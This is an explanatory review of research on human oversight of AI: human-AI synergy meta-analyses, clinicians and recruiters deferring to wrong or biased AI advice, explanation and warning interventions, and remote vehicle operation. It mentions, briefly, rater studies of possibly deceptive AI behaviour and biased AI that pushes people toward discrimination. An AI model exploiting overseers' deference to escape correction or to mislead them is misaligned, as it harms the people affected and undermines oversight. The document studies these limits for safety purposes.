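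None of the studies varied feedback experimentally, so something else about those ten may account for their better results. Berger and colleagues also examined three datasets that recorded individual trials. Participants learned to agree more with a better-performing AI only when they had informative signals about it. Agreeing more reduces the loss but cannot produce synergy by itself, because a person who always agrees with the AI gets exactly the AI's score. People can beat that score only if they learn which of the AI's answers to reject.

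Useful feedback is also hard to arrange in many jobs. An official who rejects a benefit claim, for example, may never find out that it was valid. Berger and colleagues note that late or unreliable feedback hinders learning.

### What the early experiments leave out

All the AI systems in the 2024 analysis predate mid-2023, and some were simple statistical models or, as in the bird task, used staged predictions. Online crowdworkers supplied 164 of the 370 comparisons. The tasks were mostly short and had known answers. Berger and colleagues found that every comparison came from a laboratory or online setting.

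Only two of the 370 comparisons in the meta-analysis involved a system that acted unless the participant vetoed it. The meta-analysis therefore covers almost entirely advice to a human in the loop and provides almost no evidence about a human on the loop. It also excludes tasks that neither the person nor the AI could do alone, where a combination might be most useful.

A referee quoted in Nature Human Behaviour's *Peer Review Information* objected that an early version of the paper relied on averages, which barely reflect the rare failures that organisations keep people in high-stakes work to catch. The referee gave the example of software, where an error rate of 0.1 percent can cripple a system. The published paper accepts the point and proposes weighting errors by their cost. The experiments had a median of 30 trials, so few of them could have shown whether people catch rare failures.

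### Current language models

Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, repeated their earlier analysis for generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. They pooled 1,955 effect sizes from 420 peer-reviewed papers, almost none of which were in the earlier analysis. Combinations of people and AI again beat people alone, by 0.53 (0.45 to 0.61), and again fell short of the better of the two, by 0.35 (0.18 to 0.52). Leaving out unusual experiments reduced the shortfall to 0.20.

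This result weakens the evidence of improvement in the first analysis, where the average rose from −0.56 for studies published in 2020 to +0.11 for those published in 2023. The two collections of studies differ too much to say that combinations have got worse, but newer AI has not made synergy the usual outcome.

The second analysis also has weaknesses. Only 54 of its 451 experiments measured the AI alone, so its finding on synergy comes from a small part of the literature. AI agents searched for papers, screened them and extracted the figures, and the researchers checked samples of just 30 papers at each stage. An auditing agent built on a different company's model found no wrong averages, standard deviations or sample sizes in its own sample of 30, though the researchers warn that different models can make the same mistakes.

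*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, October 2026) reports an experiment in which 416 online raters made 35,613 judgements on 3,957 items, including factual questions, possibly deceptive AI behaviour and plans that might be unsafe. The most common answer among three unaided raters was right 62.5 percent of the time, and Anthropic's Sonnet model was right 65.3 percent of the time. The raters and the model often failed on different items, so someone who always picked the right answer when either had it would have scored 78.0 percent.

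No method came close to that figure. The researchers tried 260 combinations of dataset, confidence measure and human–AI pairing, with several rules for choosing between the two answers. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the test results, the average was 0.3 percentage points below that of the human or the AI alone, whichever was better. *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* reported a similar result from an earlier experiment with OpenAI's GPT-5-mini. Choosing by confidence reached 69.3 percent, compared with 68.9 percent for the AI alone.

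Helping the raters beforehand did not solve the problem. Shi and colleagues showed some raters three candidate answers from Sonnet, each with a short rationale. Others had help from Google's Gemini, which divided the task into parts, suggested answers where its confidence was high and left the rest to the rater.

| Accuracy of three raters together | Unaided | With help |
|---|---|---|
| Three answers from Sonnet, all items | 62.5% | 61.7% |
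| Three answers from Sonnet, items Sonnet got wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% |
| Task divided by Gemini, all items | 62.5% | 64.5% |
| Task divided by Gemini, items Gemini got wrong | 36.2% | 21.8% |

Gemini's help raised overall accuracy, but the raters corrected far fewer of its errors. That may be a bad tradeoff for someone whose job is oversight. On detailed plans that were unsafe, accuracy fell from 89.7 percent to 81.2 percent with Sonnet's help and 84.9 percent with Gemini's. The researchers caution that these comparisons do not prove the assistance caused the change. They also deliberately chose tasks on which AI models did poorly, so people had more to correct than they would in many jobs.

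The experiment does support keeping people involved in one respect, because human errors overlapped less with a model's errors than the two models' errors overlapped with each other. Always choosing the correct answer when either a person or a model gave it would have scored at least 78.1 percent on the test items, compared with 74.9 percent for the same method with Sonnet and Gemini. A second AI is cheaper than a human reviewer, but in this experiment it could have raised accuracy less.

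### Dividing the work

Most of these experiments had the person and the AI answer the same question. Only three of the 106 in the 2024 analysis gave them separate parts of the job in advance, and their average gain of 0.22 could easily be chance. One was the summarising experiment. In another, physical therapists gave feedback on the features an AI used to assess a patient, and the AI then made the assessment. With their feedback, the AI was right 93 percent of the time, compared with 87 percent without it and 75 percent for the therapists alone. In their 2026 analysis, Vaccaro and colleagues found that dividing the labour was associated with better results, compared both with people alone and with whichever of the person or the AI did better alone. They did not correct for the number of features they tested, and they say the link still needs to be checked in controlled experiments.

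Synergy is possible with current language models even when the person keeps the final say. In *AI Agents for Inventory Control* (2026), participants made stock decisions with recommendations from a conventional optimisation method. Some also received advice from a language model, which built on those recommendations. Participants with both scored 0.534 on average, about 10 percent above the 0.484 of the better alternative, either the model without a person or a person with only the optimisation method. The gain is very unlikely to be an accident of who took part (p = 0.0001). But the experiment used only three stock problems, with the same demand and deliveries for everyone, so it is much weaker evidence about how the combination would do on other problems.

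## Laboratory experiments: trust and reliance on AI advice

When people score poorly with an AI's advice, they may have accepted too much wrong advice or rejected too much correct advice, and a remedy for one fault can make the other worse. Researchers cannot tell which happened from the score alone, so they also need to know what each person would have answered without the advice.

### How researchers measure reliance

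In the usual design, called a judge-advisor system, a participant answers a question alone, sees the AI's advice and then answers again. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 papers that measured whether people relied on AI appropriately, and 20 used this sequence. Over-reliance means accepting wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting right advice.

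Suppose two reviewers each answer 100 yes-or-no questions, and the AI is right on 80. Working alone, each reviewer is right on 60 of those 80 and on 10 of the other 20. After seeing the AI's advice, they change their answers only where the AI disagrees with them.

| | Reviewer A | Reviewer B |
|---|---|---|
| Switched to the AI's right answer (20 chances) | 15 | 11 |
| Switched to the AI's wrong answer (10 chances) | 4 | 8 |
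| Final answers that match the AI's | 89 | 89 |
| Final answers that are right | 81 | 73 |

Reviewers A and B agree with the AI equally often, but A ends up slightly more accurate than the AI and B ends up much less accurate. Most software logs record the agreement rate, which would not distinguish the two reviewers.

When the answer is a number, researchers often calculate the weight of advice:

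(final answer − first answer) / (advice − first answer)

If someone guesses that a man weighs 70 kilograms, sees advice of 80 and settles on 75, they have given the advice a weight of 0.5. A weight of 0 means ignoring the advice, and 1 means adopting it completely.

The evidence from these measures is narrow, since 20 of the 22 papers that Raees and Papangelis reviewed tested novices. The two-answer procedure may itself change behaviour, because people who have already committed to an answer may defer less to the advice than people who see it at the start.

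### Aversion and appreciation

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) asked people to choose whether to tie their pay to a statistical model's forecasts or a human's, often their own. One task was to predict how well business students would do. People who had watched the model make forecasts were less likely to choose it, even when they had seen it beat the human. They lost confidence in the model faster than in a person who made the same mistake.

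Logg, Minson and Moore (2019), in *Algorithm Appreciation*, had people estimate things such as a stranger's weight from a photograph, then revise their estimates after seeing advice. Participants moved their estimates further towards the same advice when they thought it came from an algorithm than when they thought it came from other people. People who made forecasts professionally gave the algorithm's advice less weight than lay people did, which made them less accurate.

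Differences in study design explain much of the conflict. Dietvorst and colleagues found aversion mainly after people had seen the model err, whereas participants in *Algorithm Appreciation* generally had not. Logg and colleagues also found that people's preference for the algorithm was weaker when the alternative was their own estimate rather than another person's.

People also seem more willing to rely on AI advice when they control the final answer. Dietvorst's participants had to accept a whole set of forecasts, while Logg's could move as far towards the advice as they liked. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), Dietvorst and colleagues found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts even slightly. Park, Varadarajan and colleagues found a similar pattern in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026), an experiment on everyday moral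 dilemmas that asked 121 people which of three AI advisers they would use for various tasks. Participants rejected all three 12 percent of the time when the task was to consult an adviser, and 38 percent of the time when it was to let one act for them. These choices were hypothetical, so they are weak evidence of how people supervise software agents at work.

Aversion to AI advice and appreciation of it are therefore better understood as responses to a situation than as fixed attitudes to machines. Users may abandon a reliable system after it makes an obvious mistake in its first week, or rely too heavily on one that starts with a run of good answers.

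### Doctors who receive wrong advice

*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which Dratsch and colleagues deliberately encouraged deference to AI advice. Twenty-seven radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to establish the system's credibility, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced readers rated 79.7 percent of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was correct but only 19.8 percent when it was wrong. The most experienced group did better, but its accuracy still fell from 82.3 to 45.5 percent when the suggestion was wrong.

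In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues tested whether doctors trained in the use of AI would still be misled by its errors. The experiment ran in Pakistan between June and August 2025 with 44 doctors, all of whom had completed 20 hours of training that included how to evaluate AI output critically. Each had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could choose whether to consult recommendations from OpenAI's ChatGPT-4o. Half the doctors were given unaltered recommendations, while the other half were given recommendations with errors planted in three of the six cases.

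Three assessors, who did not know which group a doctor was in, scored the diagnoses, the evidence for and against them, and the proposed next steps. Doctors with unaltered advice averaged 84.9 percent and those with flawed advice 73.3 percent. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14.0 percentage points (95% interval 8.3 to 19.7). The leading diagnosis was right in 90.5 percent of cases with unaltered advice and 76.1 percent with flawed advice.

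These averages include three cases in which both groups had sound advice. If the planted errors did not hurt performance on those cases, the adjusted loss on the flawed cases was about 28 points. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* reports that about 70 percent of participants in each group consulted ChatGPT. The trial had no untrained group for comparison, so it does not show that the training was useless.

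### Is it the AI or the wrong information?

Laura Zwaan, Adam Rodman and Taro Shimizu, who study diagnostic reasoning, object that the trial shows the effect of wrong information in general, not of AI in particular. The same wrong diagnosis in a colleague's note might have misled a doctor just as much.

The design supports their objection. According to the trial's registration, *Trust or Verify?* (Lahore University of Management Sciences, 2025), both groups received ChatGPT's recommendations and differed only in whether some of these contained planted errors. The researchers would have needed a third group, shown the same wrong text under a human consultant's name, to isolate the effect of the source. *Algorithm Appreciation* made that kind of comparison and found that people deferred more to the algorithm, but its participants were mostly lay people making estimates, and its professionals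 deferred less.

The trial also lacked a group without advice. Part of the 14-point gap may therefore exist because the doctors with flawed advice got less help, not because the errors harmed their performance. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) did include such a group. Its 50 doctors had a median score of 76 percent with a language model and 74 percent with conventional resources alone, a difference that could easily be chance. The model by itself scored 16 points above the doctors who had only conventional resources (*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*). The doctors in that trial gained little from a strong model, which looks more like under-reliance than over-reliance. But the doctors and cases were different, so 74 percent cannot serve as the missing baseline for the Pakistani trial.

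Other experiments show that wrong AI advice can make people less accurate than they are without it. In a trial by Jabbour and colleagues, predictions from a systematically biased AI lowered clinicians' accuracy to 61.7 percent, according to AuntMinnieEurope's *AI imaging bias reduces diagnostic accuracy*. *Local Deployment of Open-Weight Language Models in Dermatology* reports this as a fall of 11.3 percent from their unaided accuracy. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* cites a simulated study of 223 health professionals in which wrong recommendations also lowered accuracy below the unaided level.

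Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu are right that the Pakistani trial cannot show that a bias towards machines caused the loss. For a hospital that relies on its doctors to catch the AI's errors, the cause matters mainly in choosing a remedy, because the doctors in the trial missed many errors either way. If doctors go wrong because they trust computers too much, a general warning about AI might work, but if any plausible wrong answer would have misled them, they need help telling which answers are wrong.

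### Warnings and confidence signals

A follow-up trial, *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026), tested both kinds of help together. It gave six cases, with optional advice from ChatGPT-5.1, to 72 doctors who had AI training. Three of the six recommendations contained serious planted errors. Half the doctors saw only the recommendations. The others also saw how accurate ChatGPT was on standard medical tests, along with a rating and a coloured light for each recommendation.

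Three language models from different companies supplied the ratings. According to the registration by Lahore University of Management Sciences, the light turned red if the models' average confidence fell below ChatGPT's usual accuracy. It turned green only if all three were completely confident, and was orange in between.

Doctors with the warnings scored 7.6 points higher (95% interval 1.4 to 13.9). This gain was roughly half the size of the loss in the earlier trial, though that trial used a different AI model and different doctors. The interval includes gains too small to matter much. Every doctor in the treatment group saw both the general accuracy figure and the case-by-case light, so the trial cannot show which of them helped. The overall gain also does not show how much of the improvement came from doctors catching more errors and how much from their accepting sound advice more readily.

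The light is a second opinion from other AI models, so its value depends on whether they can spot the error. They can probably do so more easily when a researcher has inserted a mistake into otherwise sound advice than when a model has made the mistake unprompted. Shi and colleagues found that two models' errors overlapped more than a model's errors overlapped with people's. An unprompted error could therefore get a green light, which would give the doctor more reason to accept it.

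### Explanations

Developers often add explanations so that users can judge whether a recommendation is sound. The largest recent test of this approach is *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025), which *Nature Medicine* published in August 2026 under a different title. The researchers showed 623 members of the public 12 photographs each and asked whether the mark on the skin was melanoma or a harmless mole. The AI was right on ten of the 12. Everyone saw its prediction and confidence, and some also saw a heat map of the image regions that most influenced the prediction, similar images with the same label, or a written explanation from a language model.

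Average accuracy rose from 69.7 percent without AI to 75.8 percent with it. The table gives the change in percentage points for each version.

| Help shown | All images | AI right | AI wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prediction only | +4.8 | +8.6 | −14.6 |
| With a heat map | +5.5 | +9.5 | −15.3 |
| With similar images | +6.3 | +10.9 | −17.0 |
| With a written explanation | +7.7 | +13.4 | −21.1 |

Each step that increased the gain from right advice also increased the loss from wrong advice. This pattern would result if explanations made people follow the AI more without helping them tell good advice from bad. The loss from wrong advice was significantly larger with written explanations than with the prediction alone (p = 0.035). Written explanations still gave the best overall result because the AI was usually right. If people's reactions stayed the same, written explanations would give better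 results than the prediction alone as long as the AI was right more than about 58 percent of the time.

Written explanations improved the average answer for lay people with no doctor to ask, but they are a poor tool for oversight, where the person's job is to notice the AI's errors. Most of the improvement came from fewer false alarms. Accuracy on harmless moles rose by 11.1 points. Half the images showed melanomas, so given the average gain, accuracy on those can have risen by only about one point.

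The study's 153 primary care doctors had the harder task of naming the skin disease in a photograph without a list of options. Their first answer was right only 11.5 percent of the time without AI, and help from the AI raised that by 21.5 points. DHInsights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports that they gained most from the prediction alone, 25.8 points compared with 17.7 with a written explanation, though the difference was not significant. The written explanations did bring the doctors' confidence closer to their accuracy.

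Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, a summary from the lead researcher's department, reports that the doctors' accuracy held steady even when the AI gave bad advice with a convincing rationale. This is weaker evidence of resistance than it seems, because the doctors were right 11.5 percent of the time and had little accuracy to lose, while the lay participants started near 70 percent on a simpler question. A better comparison is with 320 medical students who did the same task as the doctors. The students deferred more to wrong advice, which suggests that experience protects people.

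The doctors also left much of the AI's help unused. The researchers had chosen images so that the AI would be right on about 79 percent of them, yet only about 33 percent of the doctors' first answers were right after they saw its suggestions. The right diagnosis was among their three answers about 60 percent of the time, so many doctors evidently listed it without putting it first. A reviewer can resist bad advice by being slow to accept any advice, but in this experiment that would have meant passing up many correct suggestions.

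Other trials give little reason to expect explanations to expose errors. In the trial by Jabbour and colleagues, adding explanations to the biased predictions raised clinicians' accuracy from 61.7 to 63.9 percent, which was not a statistically significant change. *Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances trust and confidence in diagnosing melanoma* (2023) tested explanations based on features that dermatologists already use. The explanations increased dermatologists' trust in the system and confidence in their own diagnoses, but not their accuracy. A hospital that judged the tool by a satisfaction survey would have missed this lack of improvement.

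### Answering first

Cognitive forcing means arranging a task so that people have to think before they can accept advice. The simplest form makes them record their own answer before they see the AI's. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this form, a delay before the advice appeared, and advice shown only on request. The 199 participants accepted wrong advice less often with these designs than with ordinary explanations. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited most. Participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced over-reliance the most, so a company that chooses its interface by user approval may well reject the most effective one.

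In the skin study, Xu and colleagues tested whether it matters when people see the AI's suggestion. Half the participants in each group answered before seeing it, and half saw it first. Everyone answered twice to keep the effort similar. When the suggestion came first, both the public and the doctors did worse on cases the AI got wrong. Doctors deferred particularly strongly when the suggestion came with a written explanation. Zewe, in *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, reports a proposal based on these results to have users state a diagnosis first and then let the AI point out other possibilities.

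Answering before seeing the AI's advice has the best support of these remedies for reducing deference to wrong advice, because two quite different experiments found the effect and one of them included practising doctors. It cannot help a person who has no independent way to reach an answer, and it will not expose an error that the person would also have made. Such shared errors were common in the experiments in *Beyond AI advice*. Answering first also takes much of the time that the AI was supposed to save. That may be worthwhile for a head scan, but a clerk with 14 seconds per file cannot form a first opinion worth recording.

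No intervention works in every setting. Among the papers that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, seven reported that an intervention improved appropriate reliance, five reported that it made reliance worse and six reported no clear effect.

### When the recommendation discriminates

A medical error can contradict something in the patient's file, such as a test result. Discrimination is harder to see in a single case. If two applicants are equally qualified, either choice looks reasonable, and the bias appears only when somebody counts how often each group is chosen.

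*The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), from the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, tested whether professionals would correct a discriminatory AI. In the experiment, 1,400 people who worked in human resources or banking in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with recommendations from either a generic AI that discriminated by gender or one programmed to be fair. Participants were as likely to follow the generic AI as the fair one, and their oversight did not prevent the generic AI's discrimination. Decisions made with the fair AI were less biased, though participants' own prejudices still affected them.

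In interviews afterwards, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness, and the researchers concluded that overseers need guidance on when to override the AI. Overseers told to watch for unfairness would still rarely be able to see it in a single file.

Kyra Wilson and colleagues at the University of Washington found a larger shift in *No Thoughts Just AI* (2025). They asked 528 people to screen résumés for 16 occupations, with or without a simulated AI, and signalled each candidate's race through names and group memberships. Participants who worked without AI, or with an AI whose recommendations were racially unbiased, chose candidates of every race at equal rates. When the AI's recommendations favoured a group, participants favoured it too, in up to 90 percent of cases.

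Unlike the first Pakistani trial, this experiment included people who worked without AI, so the change can be attributed to the recommendations. The 90 percent figure is the upper end of the range, not the average. The candidates' qualifications were also matched, so participants never had to pass over a better candidate to agree with the AI. A recruiter with a clearly stronger applicant from the disfavoured group would have a reason to object.

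Some participants took an implicit association test before screening candidates. The test measures how quickly a person links pairs of ideas, in this case race and social status. These participants were up to 13 percent more likely to choose candidates who went against the stereotype, a modest benefit compared with the AI's influence. Wilson and colleagues also found that the AI's recommendations could sway people who thought them poor or unimportant, another case where reliance differed from stated trust.

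In both experiments, changing the AI did more than having a person check each decision. An employer could compare selection rates across groups, as is often done under discrimination law to identify disparate impact, and correct the tool if the rates diverge. Such systemic oversight would not depend on a recruiter spotting bias in a single résumé.

### From planted errors to daily work

Researchers who plant errors also decide how often the AI fails. The Pakistani trials included errors in half the recommendations, and Dratsch and colleagues gave wrong advice on 30 percent of the test mammograms. If wrong advice lowers performance by 28 points on each flawed case, as it may have in the trial of 44 doctors, the average loss is 14 points when half the advice is wrong. It would be 1.4 points if 5 percent were wrong and doctors reacted the same way.

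A doctor who meets three bad recommendations in 75 minutes has reason to grow suspicious, whereas one who sees a serious error every few months may have stopped checking. Dratsch's run of ten correct answers gives some indication of how a good record makes people less vigilant, but a session of an hour or two cannot reproduce the effect of a year of reliable service. The doctors in Pakistan also had over 12 minutes per case. In an editorial on the trial by Jabbour and colleagues, Rohan Khera and co-authors warned that the time pressure many clinicians face would probably make such errors worse.

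Other features of daily work could reduce the harm. A doctor can examine the patient again, order a test or ask a colleague, and a patient who fails to improve is a sign that the diagnosis was wrong. Written cases leave most of this out. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* notes that most randomised evidence on language models in diagnosis comes from static cases or structured tasks rather than consultations in which the doctor is still gathering information.

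*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial with real patients that found no signs of doctors deferring to a chatbot. The researchers compared doctors' notes from consultations with and without the chatbot's help. A classifier could barely tell the two sets apart (p = 0.81), and the notes did not differ significantly in history-taking, examination, diagnosis, tests or treatment. The researchers took this as evidence that doctors were not simply adopting the chatbot's assessments, but similar notes could also mean that the doctors ignored the chatbot, or that it usually agreed with what they would have written anyway. Because the researchers planted no errors, the comparison cannot show how many mistakes the doctors would have caught.

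## Laboratory experiments: controlling machines from a distance

A remote operator has a partial picture that is already out of date, and any command takes effect later still. These handicaps limit what even a skilled and attentive person can add. By contrast, a doctor reviewing an AI's diagnosis usually has a file that doesn't change while she reads it.

### From the camera to the wheels

Remote control is a loop, and the operator can lose information or time at every step. In a remotely driven car, the first step is sensing. The operator sees only what the cameras show, and an ordinary single-lens camera gives only indirect clues to depth. Unless the car has microphones, the operator cannot hear a siren.

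Software then compresses the video to fit a mobile connection, which removes detail. 4G connections average about 3 to 8 megabits per second, according to *Driving Through the Network* (Trautmannsheimer, Azab and Diermeyer, 2026). For *Enabling Teleoperated Driving in Everyday’s Traffic Scenarios* (2023), Neumeier asked people online to rate clips of ten real driving scenes at five levels of quality. The 70 respondents with usable answers found no level good enough for remote driving on a suburban road on a rainy night or a motorway in rain at dawn or dusk. These opinions may be too strict, because in an experiment by Hoffmann and colleagues, summarised by Trautmannsheimer and colleagues, people complained about compressed video before their reactions became measurably slower.

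Transmission adds a variable delay. Neumeier measured mobile networks from moving cars in Germany and concluded that remote driving was possible in principle, but that network performance varied too much to rely on at all times.

The operator then has to interpret the picture on a screen, which is usually flat and gives a narrower view than a driver's seat. *Human-Centered Design and Evaluation of a Workplace for the Remote Assistance* (2023) cites earlier research in which remote observers using video did poorly at orienting themselves and identifying objects. Remote operators also cannot feel the forces of braking and cornering. The German aerospace centre, DLR (2025), describes moving seats and platforms that imitate these forces.

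The operator then gives a command, often with a wheel and pedals that convey little of the road's resistance. The command travels back over the network to the machine, which can be slow to carry it out. In *5G-Enabled Teleoperated Driving* (2025), a test with a real vehicle, the lag between a steering command and the vehicle's response reached 750 milliseconds. The steering system largely determined how the vehicle responded, so a faster network alone would not eliminate the lag. The researchers considered the vehicle safe only below 20 km/h.

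### What delay does to driving

At 50 km/h, a car travels about 7 metres during a 500-millisecond round-trip signal delay, in addition to the distance it covers while the operator reacts. If a driver in the car takes one second to react and then brakes at 7 metres per second squared, the car stops in just under 28 metres. A remote driver with the same reactions and an extra half-second of delay could go no faster than about 42.5 km/h and still stop in that distance. Neumeier therefore proposed software that recommends lower speeds as latency rises.

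Slowing down helps with steering too. A remote driver who turns the wheel and sees no response may turn it further, and the car then swings too far. At walking pace the driver can wait to see the effect of each movement before making the next.

An experiment published in 2019 by Neumeier and five colleagues shows both effects. In a simulator, 28 licensed drivers drove a slalom between pylons, followed a curving road and parked. The researchers added a round-trip delay of 0, 300 or 600 milliseconds, half in each direction, and the equipment itself added about 66 more.

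| Median result | No added delay | 300 ms added to round trip | 600 ms added to round trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slalom, average speed | 20.1 km/h | 17.9 km/h | 14.9 km/h |
| Slalom, sharpest steering angle | 23.8° | 28.0° | 35.0° |
| Curving road, average speed | 38.3 km/h | 34.6 km/h | 31.4 km/h |
| Parking, average speed | 4.3 km/h | 4.6 km/h | 4.0 km/h |
| Workload score | 4.5 | 7.5 | 13.0 |

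In the slalom, people drove significantly slower and steered more sharply with 300 milliseconds of added delay. With 600 milliseconds, the typical driver turned the wheels as far as they would go, and cars left the lane significantly more often. On the curving road, the shorter delay led to harder braking but no significant change in speed or lane-keeping. The longer delay lowered speed and made the car's position in the lane about 35 percent more variable. Delay made no significant difference to parking.

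Drivers slowed down, but this made up for little of the delay. In the slalom, their speed fell by a quarter while the total delay rose tenfold, so the distance the car travelled between a command and its visible effect grew from about 0.4 metres to 2.8 metres.

*Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), a report by the office of US Senator Edward J. Markey, cites this experiment for the claim that a latency of only 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. That claim goes further than the evidence, because the experiment did not measure collisions and the participants drove in sunshine on roads with nothing unrelated to the driving task. The experiment shows that latency makes a car harder to control, especially when the task needs a lot of steering. Neumeier considered a round-trip latency below 300 milliseconds sufficient for trained operators.

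The Markey report also compares the figure with companies' one-way latencies, which makes those delays look shorter than they are. A delay of 150 milliseconds in each direction is a 300-millisecond round trip. But most of the companies use remote assistance rather than remote driving, and according to the report, no research has identified a dangerous latency for assistance. Trautmannsheimer and colleagues' summary of the experiment also omits that the 150-millisecond delay was added in each direction, so readers could mistake it for the total added delay.

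Their own simulator study gave 25 people more eventful drives, with a box rolling into the road, passengers getting off a bus and a faulty railway crossing. The system took about 413 milliseconds to show the result of a steering movement before the researchers added 100 or 300 more. Its shortest delay was therefore longer than the middle delay in the 2019 experiment. Crashes were 2.29 times as frequent with the larger added delay, but the 95 percent interval ran from 0.69 to 7.55, so the study could not establish whether delay caused more crashes.

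Drivers with 300 milliseconds of added delay and fairly clear video drove about as fast as those in the best condition. Trautmannsheimer and colleagues treat this as an acceptable operating point, but the similar speed could equally mean that drivers failed to compensate for the delay. The researchers place more weight on heart measurements as an early sign of strain. These are hard to interpret because the published results contradictorily show both a faster pulse and longer gaps between heartbeats at longer delays.

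At higher speeds, smaller delays may matter. In *Effects of simulated time delay on teleoperators' performance in inter-urban conditions*, 72 people followed another car round a bend in a simulator. They held their speed and distance less steadily with a delay of 250 milliseconds, but not with a delay of 150. *The Effects of Visual and Control Latency on Piloting a Quadcopter* (2018) describes a study by Blissing and colleagues in which people drove real cars through a slalom while headsets delayed what they saw. Drivers could compensate by changing how they drove, though the tests were short.

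The longest safe delay in remote driving depends on speed, the amount of steering and the distance to the nearest obstacle, so no single limit fits all situations. A delay that is harmless while parking may be too long on a bend.

### Arriving at an unfamiliar scene

These experiments tested people who were already driving, whereas an operator who answers a call has to work out where the machine is, what has gone wrong and what the people nearby are about to do.

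The clearest timings come from studies of people sitting inside automated cars. In *Emergency automation off*, drivers watched a video until the automation handed back control 2, 5 or 8 seconds before a hazard. Few coped safely with 2 seconds' notice, but most did with 5 or 8. *Regaining situational awareness as a user in charge*, published by the UK government, gives response times of 3 to 20 seconds across studies.

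Mutzenich and three colleagues predicted that a remote operator will probably need longer than a driver in the car, having seen nothing of the road before the call (summarised in Royal Holloway, 2021). Even the in-car times are long enough to show the problem. At 50 km/h a car travels 69 metres in five seconds and 278 in twenty, compared with 7 metres during half a second of latency. The car can therefore travel much farther while a new operator works out what is going on than it does during the network delay. A remote person cannot rescue a moving car from an emergency that began before the call, so the car has to be able to stop safely by itself.

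Once the vehicle has stopped, the quality of the operator's display matters more than the speed of the operator's first response. Extra video can make people less aware of a driving scene. In Mutzenich's (2022) *Situation Awareness of Remote Vehicle Operators*, people did worse on tests of awareness with a rear-view feed than without one. In another of her experiments, people reacted faster and more accurately with a headset showing the scene all around them than with a screen.

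Headsets can cause motion sickness, which short tests can miss. Neumeier and colleagues avoided headsets because they feared motion sickness in sessions that lasted up to an hour. Jennings and colleagues found in experiments with helicopter pilots that longer delays made sickness more frequent and more severe. A headset that helps someone understand a scene in a brief trial may be unusable for a whole shift on a slow connection.

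In 2022, the National Academies listed ways to quickly regain situation awareness as an open research need. This applied to people overseeing highly automated systems in general, whose attention is likely to be elsewhere when something unusual happens.

### Driving, drawing a path or answering a question

*Evaluation of Teleoperation Concepts to solve Automated Vehicle Disengagements* (Brecht, Gehrke and colleagues, 2024) describes remote driving and remote assistance as ways to resolve a disengagement, the point at which automated driving cannot continue. In remote assistance, the operator can mark points on a map or image for the car to drive through, which is called waypoint guidance, or answer a single yes-or-no question.

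| | Remote driving | Waypoint guidance | Yes-or-no question |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the operator sends | Continuous steering and braking | A path | One answer |
| Who reacts if a child steps out | The operator, after a delay, unless the car intervenes | The car | The car |
| Effect of an extra half-second | Every correction comes later | The path arrives later | The answer arrives later |
| What the car must still do | Obey the controls | Follow the path and avoid obstacles | Find the right option, then carry it out |

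When the operator does less, the car's own software has to get more right. A yes-or-no question works when the car has found a way past a parked van and needs permission to use it. But if the car has mistaken a queue of traffic for parked vehicles, either answer may leave it stuck or in the wrong place, so the operator needs a way to reject the question as mistaken.

Even a remote operator's quick answer can be out of date by the time it reaches the car. A cyclist might enter a gap in traffic just after the operator approves it, so the car must check the gap again before it moves.

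There is little experimental evidence on which form of help works best. In a laboratory experiment, 18 people used an interface to resolve six real driving situations. They liked waypoints least, but workload, usability and the time they took did not differ reliably between methods. With so few participants, the experiment could have missed sizeable differences.

Remote driving also takes more steps. Experts interviewed for *A User-Centered Teleoperation GUI for Automated Vehicles* (2025) described an operator who assesses the scene, drives past the problem, brings the car back to a safe state and asks it to resume. One expert stressed that the car must signal to the operator when it can drive itself again. The operator cannot answer anyone else during these steps.

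### How many machines one person can supervise

Fan-out depends on how long a machine can run unattended and how long each intervention takes. If *N* is the time it can be left alone and *I* is the time per intervention, then roughly

fan-out = N/I + 1

If each machine runs for ten minutes and then needs 30 seconds of help, one operator can handle 600/30 + 1, or 21, machines. While the operator helps one machine, the other 20 run by themselves, and each gets its turn every ten and a half minutes.

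The time an operator spends understanding the scene counts as part of *I*. If the operator needs 15 seconds to get oriented before those 30 seconds of help, fan-out drops from 21 to about 14. Better automation raises fan-out by lengthening the time between calls, but it may also lower fan-out by leaving operators only the strangest situations, which take longer to understand.

The formula also assumes that machines take turns. If the 21 machines instead need help at random times, and both running times and intervention times vary widely around the same averages (exponentially, in the standard queueing model), a machine waits about 95 seconds on average before the operator starts to deal with it. The operator is still idle 13 percent of the time, because requests bunch together and leave gaps.

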